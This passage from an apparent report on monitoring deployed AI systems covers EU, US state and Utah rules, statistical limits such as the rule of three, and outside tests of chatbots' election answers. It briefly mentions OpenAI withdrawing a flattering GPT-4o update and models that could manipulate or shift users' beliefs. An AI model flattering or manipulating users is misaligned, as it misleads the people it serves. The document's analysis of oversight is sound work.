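- Security: can people attack or misuse it?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Participants wanted to know, for example, how people change their behaviour after using a system for some time. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

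Some barriers apply to every category. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring, and companies share little information about incidents. Monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are hard to find, and competition rewards companies for releasing products quickly. Participants also said that pop-up surveys mostly attract unhappy users, and that companies have little reason to report their own incidents. The workshops did not settle who should do the monitoring or who should fix the problems it reveals.

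The gaps are widest for social effects. Rao and colleagues found no settled way to measure whether a system benefits people. They also found that incident logs are poor at capturing harm that is spread across thousands of people and may not be visible in any one of them. The NIST report leaves broad social indicators outside its scope.

The findings come from workshop notes and published papers, so they show which obstacles practitioners recognise but not how common or serious each one is.

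### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts the main duty to monitor on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Article 72 (reproduced by activeMind.legal) requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, so that the provider can tell whether the system still complies with the Act.

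Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers have two to 15 days to report, depending on the type and severity of the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). If the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, can't reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours, it takes on the provider's reporting duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. Authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures.

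These duties have not yet taken practical effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation postponed only the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements. The monitoring and incident reporting duties are in a different chapter, but they cover only high-risk systems, so they have nothing to apply to until the definition takes effect. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for incident reporting.

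Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The European Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which leaves companies three months to use them before the first deadline. The rules cover a high-risk system already on the market when they begin only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If an AI benefits adviser launched in an EU city in 2026 and counted as high-risk, its provider might have no duty to monitor it until August 2030.

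Article 72 requires continuous monitoring, which can detect gradual effects as well as sudden failures. The Act also requires providers to use the results to look for new risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a gradual effect counts if it threatens one of these. But suppose a school uses AI to mark essays, and pupils learn to write in the bland style that earns the best marks. The marks could remain accurate and the provider compliant while the essays all became alike. Article 72 doesn't require the provider to ask whether accurate marking is still the right goal, so it requires only what Argyris called single-loop learning.

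Lawmakers did, however, respond to one social effect of AI by passing new legislation that changes what companies may offer. The omnibus adds a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Its preamble cites the widespread use of such systems since the Act's adoption.

### General-purpose models and the European code of practice

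A general chatbot is usually not high-risk under the Act, but the model inside it may come under separate rules. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable or widely used ones, have had to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The omnibus did not postpone these duties. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

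A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies may decline to sign it, as Meta did that month, and show compliance in another way. The safety chapter requires signatories to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks, monitor models after release, and check at least once a year whether their safety framework is adequate.

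The code therefore covers some gradual effects. A company that found that its model was slowly shifting millions of users' beliefs would have reason to treat this as a systemic risk. It would have less reason to investigate whether the model makes people lonelier, unless it had already identified loneliness as a risk on that scale. The annual check covers whether the company's safety measures work, and the company still decides what its product is for.

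The omnibus also strengthens the AI Office as a third-party administrator. With some exceptions, the office alone supervises products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. It can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve records, and it can inspect offices and impose fines. Mozilla had none of these powers over YouTube. The office may also act on a complaint. But it enforces the Act's existing duties, so it cannot fine a company for a social effect that breaks no rule. It can also be slow to start, because when a national authority suspects a violation, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

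### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a search for gradual social effects. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess their systemic risks at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks listed in the law include effects on elections, public debate, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being, and such an effect can count even if no single post causes an incident.

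Companies must then reduce the risks, for example by changing how they rank posts, and pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. This divides the work much as in the city example. The platform holds the data and makes the changes, while auditors and researchers can check for anything it has overlooked.

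The platform still writes the first assessment, and researchers have to know enough to ask for the right data. The law also doesn't require a company to reconsider what it counts as success. If Facebook's feed made people angrier, the company might have to change the ranking, but it could keep judging the feed by comments.

These rules apply to a chatbot only if it qualifies as a very large platform or search engine, or is part of one. For those systems, the omnibus makes the Digital Services Act's assessments and audits the starting point, and lets the AI Office investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

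### California and New York

The two US state laws concentrate on disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. Catastrophic risk broadly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

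New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither law covers gradual social effects, because both concern catastrophes and specific incidents. Neither requires a developer to review its product's goals. Even the Medicare breach would probably not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and serious signs of catastrophic risk. If it had, the law would have required OpenAI to notify California but not Australia.

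| Law | When it applies | Does it reach gradual social effects? | What must someone review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Only as risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Whether the system still complies |
| EU AI Act and code, models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025 | Some, such as mass manipulation | Whether the safety framework is adequate |
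| Digital Services Act | Now, for designated services | Yes, including effects on well-being and public debate | The risks of the service, every year |
| California | Since 1 January 2026 | No | The plan for catastrophic risk |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | No | The plan for catastrophic risk |

An operator could obey all five sets of rules and never ask whether the standard it set at launch was right. Lawmakers may have good reason not to require that question, since a government that could dictate what a chatbot is for would also have great influence over what it tells people. Requiring a company only to publish something like a Reward Report, including evidence for and against its goals, would avoid much of this danger.

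### Models that nobody operates centrally

These arrangements work best when one company operates the system. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone can then download, alter and run the model without the developer seeing the conversations. A company that hosts the model sees only what happens on its own servers. Someone who runs it on a laptop is both operator and user, and may be the only person who sees what it does.

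Suppose 2,000 small companion apps use the same open model, each has 500 users, and the model seriously harms one user in 1,000. That is 1,000 people harmed, but an average of only one for every two apps, so most app owners will see one case or none. A single company with the same million users would have all 1,000 cases in its own records, whether or not it looked for them.

The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone tracks how people use open models and shares the results.

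European law deals with part of the problem. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A company that builds hiring software on an open general-purpose model would therefore need an agreement with the model's developer. But the developer can't make agreements with users it doesn't know about, and most of them aren't building high-risk systems.

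Outside researchers can keep an exact copy of an open model and test it for years without anyone's permission, while a company can change or withdraw a closed chatbot halfway through a study. But to learn about an open model's social effects, researchers still have to find the people who use it.

An outsider could do some of this by collecting reports about a particular open model from all the apps that use it. In the example, 1,000 scattered cases might then become a visible pattern. The apps would need to disclose which model and version they run, because a user who has talked to "Emma" for a year may not know.

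## How to tell whether a feedback loop works

A feedback loop can generate data and meetings for years without helping anyone. Evaluators can judge it by five criteria: coverage of the people affected, sensitivity, delay, false alarms, and whether its findings change anything.

| Criterion | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whose harm could come to light? | Share of affected people, group by group, whom a working channel reaches |
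| Sensitivity | If an effect of a given size exists, how likely are people to detect it? | Share of known or planted problems that staff find |
| Delay | How long does the harm continue? | Days from the first harm to a correction that works |
| False alarms | How many alarms have nothing behind them? | Share of investigated alarms that turn out to be wrong |
| Action | Do findings change the system or its standard? | Share of confirmed problems that lead to a change, and to a check that it worked |

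To measure coverage, evaluators list everyone the system affects and ask how they would learn of harm to each group. Suppose the city's benefits adviser affects 10,000 residents: 6,000 use it, 3,000 avoid it and have lost the counter they used to visit, and 1,000 relied on a charity that has closed. A thumbs-down button covers only the 6,000 users, or 60 per cent of those affected, while a telephone survey of randomly chosen residents could reach all three groups.

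Some feedback channels are officially open but rarely used by some of the people they are meant to serve. If residents over 70 make up 40 per cent of the people affected but send in 5 per cent of the complaints, the city should phone some of them before concluding that they are content. The test for groups that file too many reports would miss these residents because they file too few.

### What a clean record can rule out

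Suppose a hospital uses a new AI system on 100 patients and none of them comes to serious harm. The risk could still be well above zero. If p is each patient's chance of harm, and the cases are independent, the chance that n patients all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

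(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the risk of harm could still be about 3 per cent after 100 patients have been treated without any. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. The rule works well for samples of more than 30.

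The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's visit. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the plan. Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check a 10 per cent sample each month and every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a clinician.

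To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. By the rule of three, finding no serious adverse events after 100 patients rules out only rates above about 3 per cent, and after 500 patients only rates above about 0.6 per cent. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm in the first 500.

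Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 observed cases. If only a reviewing physician could spot the error, and physicians review 10 per cent of prescriptions, it takes about 300,000 prescriptions. The pilot should be better at detecting side effects that patients notice. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports weekly check-ins with patients, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* says the company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

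Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If somebody had followed that many patients and found no serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would be 0.03 per cent. But in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company cites a different result, that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations. Agreement doesn't show how a treatment affected the patient, and a physician may miss the same warning sign as the software.

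The agreement target is much better at catching common faults. If physicians would disagree with one prescription in ten over the long run, the system would have only about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 agreements in its first 100 cases. But the state has to define agreement. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the system recommended. In 97 per cent of cases, either the first physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic would therefore meet a 95 per cent target only if a second physician's approval counted as agreement.

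These steps are probably enough for acne creams, whose likeliest side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to Nolla's chief executive in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Similar steps are less reassuring for the renewal pilot, which covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a stage of 250 patients with review before each renewal and a stage of 1,000 with review afterwards. Finding no problems in samples of those sizes would rule out only problem rates above 1.2 and 0.3 per cent respectively.

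Neither pilot is large enough to detect effects on the wider health system. Nolla's adviser hopes that dermatologists will have more time for melanoma if they see fewer routine acne cases. But someone who no longer visits a dermatologist about acne may have a suspicious mole that nobody notices. Following 500 patients for a few months can't show which effect is larger.

### Reports that never arrive

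Sensitivity falls when harmed people don't report. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, shows how badly underreporting can distort a count. The US drug regulator licensed it in August 1998. In earlier trials, intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, had occurred in five of 10,054 infants who received a vaccine of this type and one of 4,633 who received a placebo, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* from the CDC, the US public health agency. The difference was not statistically significant. Later research put the extra risk at about 1 in 10,000, which would mean only about one extra case among the vaccinated infants in those trials.

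By early July 1999, the US vaccine database, VAERS, had received 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination. That number was hard to interpret. Before the vaccine, 51 in every 100,000 infants in New York went to hospital with the condition each year, as the CDC reported. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so coincidence alone would produce

1,500,000 × 51/100,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 15 cases

in the week after a dose. Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine* likewise observes that 15 may have been no more than the expected number.

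But the number of cases was probably higher than the 15 reported. In its account of the episode, the State of Oregon warned that a system that waits for people to report cases will usually miss some. On 16 July the CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine. By the end of the year VAERS held 112 reports of infants who had fallen ill before mid-August. New cases in those few weeks are unlikely to explain so large a rise, so the publicity probably prompted doctors and parents to report older cases. It may also have prompted them to report coincidental illnesses, so reviewers had to check the cases, and they confirmed 95 among infants.

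Counts of voluntary reports are unreliable, and drug regulators' guidance advises against using them to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For a side effect that appears only after a drug goes on sale, the guidance says companies should instead apply the rule of three to the number of patients in the trials. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. If nobody in a 300-person trial had it, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 per cent (3/300), even if the true rate is one in 100,000.

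The rule of three can also allow for under-reporting. If a harmed person reports with probability s, the chance that a given user is harmed and reports it is p × s, so the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, one in 100 harmed people would report the harm, and the operator has received no reports of a certain harm. That harm could still have affected 300 people, or 3 in 10,000 users. The share of harmed people who report is hard to estimate because those who didn't report are missing from the records.

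### What each day of delay costs

If a fault harms users at a steady rate until somebody corrects it,

people harmed = users × daily rate × days

If a system has 100 million daily users, a fault that harms 1 in 100,000 of them harms 1,000 people a day. The fault would harm 4,000 people if the operator corrected it in four days, roughly the time OpenAI took to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, and 90,000 if the correction took 90 days. An operator that reviews its figures only once a quarter would take 45 days on average just to notice a fault.

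The formula counts the same person twice if a fault harms her on two days. It also understates the harm when use is growing or the effects build up. Operators can still use it to decide where to save time, provided they record when the harm began, when somebody noticed it, when somebody decided what to do and when the correction reached users. The start date is usually an estimate, because harm tends to begin before anyone reports it.

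The CDC recommended stopping the use of RotaShield nearly eight months after the first illness in those 15 reports. Its advisers voted to withdraw their support for the vaccine 14 weeks later. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* explains that the July recommendation asked doctors and parents to postpone vaccination until at least November. The CDC acted before it had proof, choosing a temporary measure that it could reverse if its studies cleared the vaccine. If the suspicion had been wrong, infants would have gone without protection needlessly for some months.

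### False alarms and second checks

Rare harms produce mostly false alarms, as in the example of software that looks for signs of psychosis in ChatGPT messages. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is how common the harm is, s is the share of real cases the detector catches and f is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, works through a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9 per cent of its alarms are real. Missing a tenth of the true cases as well barely changes this, lowering the figure to 4.5 per cent.

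A second, independent check is often the easiest way to weed out false alarms. If it confirms every real case and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, about 84 per cent of confirmed alarms are real, compared with 4.9 per cent of all alarms before the check. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Asking the same model twice may repeat the first error.

Health agencies checked the voluntary reports about RotaShield against medical records. Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California, had given 16,627 doses to 9,802 infants, and its records showed who had fallen ill whether or not anyone had reported it to VAERS. Preliminary figures from Kaiser and the state of Minnesota suggested an increased risk in the first week after vaccination. Larger CDC studies then confirmed the increase.

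An operator can estimate its false-alarm rate by investigating a random sample of alarms, including ones that look trivial. If it investigates only those that look serious, it will overestimate how often its alarms are right.

### What followed from the reports

A loop can meet the other four criteria and still change nothing. The reporting systems that Dai and colleagues discuss had very different results.

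| System | Who could act on a pattern | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| VAERS (vaccine side effects) | Health agencies whose advice doctors follow | For RotaShield, a pause, further studies and withdrawal |
| US consumer finance complaints | The regulator, although banks answer each case | Replies to customers, but no known enforcement or law that came from patterns |
| Mozilla's RegretsReporter (YouTube videos) | YouTube | A public response, but no disclosed change |
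| FairFare (rideshare pay) | Drivers and legislators | Drivers organised, and the data influenced legislation |

Both VAERS and FairFare had people ready to use the combined reports, to order further studies in one case and to bargain over pay in the other. Power over the companies doesn't explain the different results by itself, since the finance regulator has plenty and FairFare had none but still influenced the law. The finance complaints system serves a different purpose, and a customer who gets her money back may think it works very well. Four cases can't establish a rule, and the changes needed also differed in difficulty, since it is easier to stop recommending a vaccine than to redesign a video platform.

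VAERS also helped change the standard for the next vaccine. *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine* (Damlo, 2007) describes a trial of 71,725 infants in which the CDC looked specifically for intussusception and found no statistically significant risk. If about half the infants received the vaccine, that was more than the 30,000 the rule of three requires for a risk of 1 in 10,000.

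To measure how well it acts on confirmed problems, an operator needs a record of what happened to each one. Suppose the city confirms 40 problems with its adviser in a year. It replies to the person who complained in 30 cases, changes the adviser in 12, and later confirms an improvement in four. The city could truthfully say that it responded to 75 per cent of the problems, even though it confirmed an improvement in only 10 per cent. The record should also include the reason for any decision to leave a problem alone, since that decision can be right.

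Action matters so much because losses at different stages multiply. If the city's channels cover 60 per cent of affected people, staff detect 70 per cent of the problems those people have, and the city corrects 30 per cent of the problems detected, it corrects about 13 per cent of all problems. Raising detection to 100 per cent would increase that to only 18 per cent, while doubling the share of detected problems that the city corrects would increase it to 25 per cent.

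Utah's renewal pilot is a small example of feedback leading to action. After the state's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it and that the pilot put residents at risk, the state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs, HealthDay reports. When Nolla applied, it met the board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees its reviews. The board's objection led to the change, which the pilot's own data might never have prompted. Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits, because most benefits were to be measured in later stages.

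### Testing the loop itself

An evaluator could measure sensitivity by mixing 50 invented complaints, each describing a different fault, into the city's real ones and recording how many of them staff identify and how long they take. If staff find 35, they detect about 70 per cent of such complaints. If they find all 50, they could still be missing up to 6 per cent, by the rule of three. The evaluator then removes the invented complaints so that nobody changes the adviser because of them.

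This tests only what happens after a complaint arrives. To test the earlier steps, the city could ask volunteers over 70 to use the adviser, look for the complaint form and try to report a problem. But volunteers who have agreed to complain can't show how many residents would bother to. Evaluators can plant only problems they have thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that staff would notice something new.

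Replaying past data tests a method on real problems instead of invented ones. Dai and colleagues replayed vaccine reports and Reddit posts, but in both cases they knew beforehand which harm or topic mattered. A stricter replay would fix every setting in advance and include periods when nothing went wrong. Suppose a method finds all five known problems in ten years of records but also raises 45 false alarms during other periods. A replay of only the five bad periods would leave out the false alarms, which make up nine in ten of the total. A replay also can't show whether managers would have acted on the alarms.

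Comparing independent channels can show how much each one misses. Suppose complaints identify 60 residents who lost their heating allowance because of the adviser, and a random telephone survey identifies 50, ten of whom had also complained. Complaints therefore caught 20 per cent of the survey's cases. If they caught the same share of all cases, the total is 60 ÷ 0.2 = 300. The two channels together found 100 people, so about 200 remain unknown. The estimate is too low if people who complain also tend to answer surveys, which is quite likely.

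Most uses of AI have no compulsory incident record to check other sources against, but California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report collisions. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage. The database had no driverless-car incidents in 57 per cent of the 128 months they studied.

### A disputed test of election answers

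Companies may reject an outsider's measurements because of the outsider's methods. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy. Researchers put voters' questions to seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

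Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the study through its API, which lets programmers send questions to a model automatically, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results through the API and on the web in a separate internal study.

The objection is reasonable in principle, because Claude without its election safeguards is a different system from the one most voters use. The nonprofit's reply answers the objection if its comparison was sound, but outsiders can check little of an internal study. Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been missing, so it is unclear how much difference they would have made. A small joint test could settle the matter. Both sides could agree on 200 questions and put each one to Claude through the API and on the web. If the API version got one in three wrong, it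 would make about 67 errors. If the safeguards cut that rate to one in ten, the web version would make about 20, and chance would be very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The same dispute had arisen two years earlier. In January 2024, election officials and AI experts tested five models through APIs and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) acknowledged that querying models through APIs is not exactly how people use chatbots. Meta objected that its model, Llama 2, was meant for developers rather than voters. The testers replied in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs were using Llama 2. Voters can therefore encounter a model in another company's product, without its developer's safeguards.

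Outside researchers who run tests of this kind should publish the questions, the answers, the date and how each question reached the model. Developers could also offer researchers an interface with the same safeguards as the public product. Without one, researchers have to choose between a large automated test that the company can dispute and a smaller test done by hand.

The 2026 study may have led to some action, since Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. But NPR published the figures on 2 November, the day before the election. One of Claude's wrong answers gave Michigan voters deadlines for registering online and by post that were later than the real ones. A correction in November could not help anyone who had relied on those dates.

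### Clinics, cars and chatbots

The importance of each criterion depends on the setting. A clinic can phone its patients, so coverage is fairly easy. Sensitivity is harder, because a clinic may never see enough patients to detect a rare but deadly side effect. If 1 in 100,000 people are harmed each day, a ninety-day delay would harm about one person at a clinic with 1,000 patients, compared with 90,000 for the chatbot with 100 million users. Clinics can therefore gain more by pooling their records than by reviewing their own every day. False alarms are also serious, because stopping a useful treatment can harm patients.

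For driverless cars, the number of miles is known and most serious crashes leave evidence. If some kind of accident had never happened in Waymo's 270 million miles, the rule of three would put its rate below about one per 90 million miles. That limit assumes the cars stayed the same throughout, so miles driven before a major software update are weaker evidence about the new version. A delay in feedback matters more than in a clinic because a faulty update can affect every car at once. Monitoring has to cover people outside the car and incidents without a collision, such as driving into a closed road.

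A general chatbot has enough users for even very rare emergencies to show up, if somebody looks for them. Gradual effects are much harder to detect, and the rule of three doesn't help, because there is no clear event to count when someone starts phoning her friends a little less. Coverage matters most here, since the people affected include friends, charities and others who never use the product. Action matters next, because only the operator can change the model, and the operator may profit from the habit. Operators can tolerate more false alarms when the response is easy to reverse, as when they delay an update for a week. They need stronger evidence before removing something people have come to depend on.
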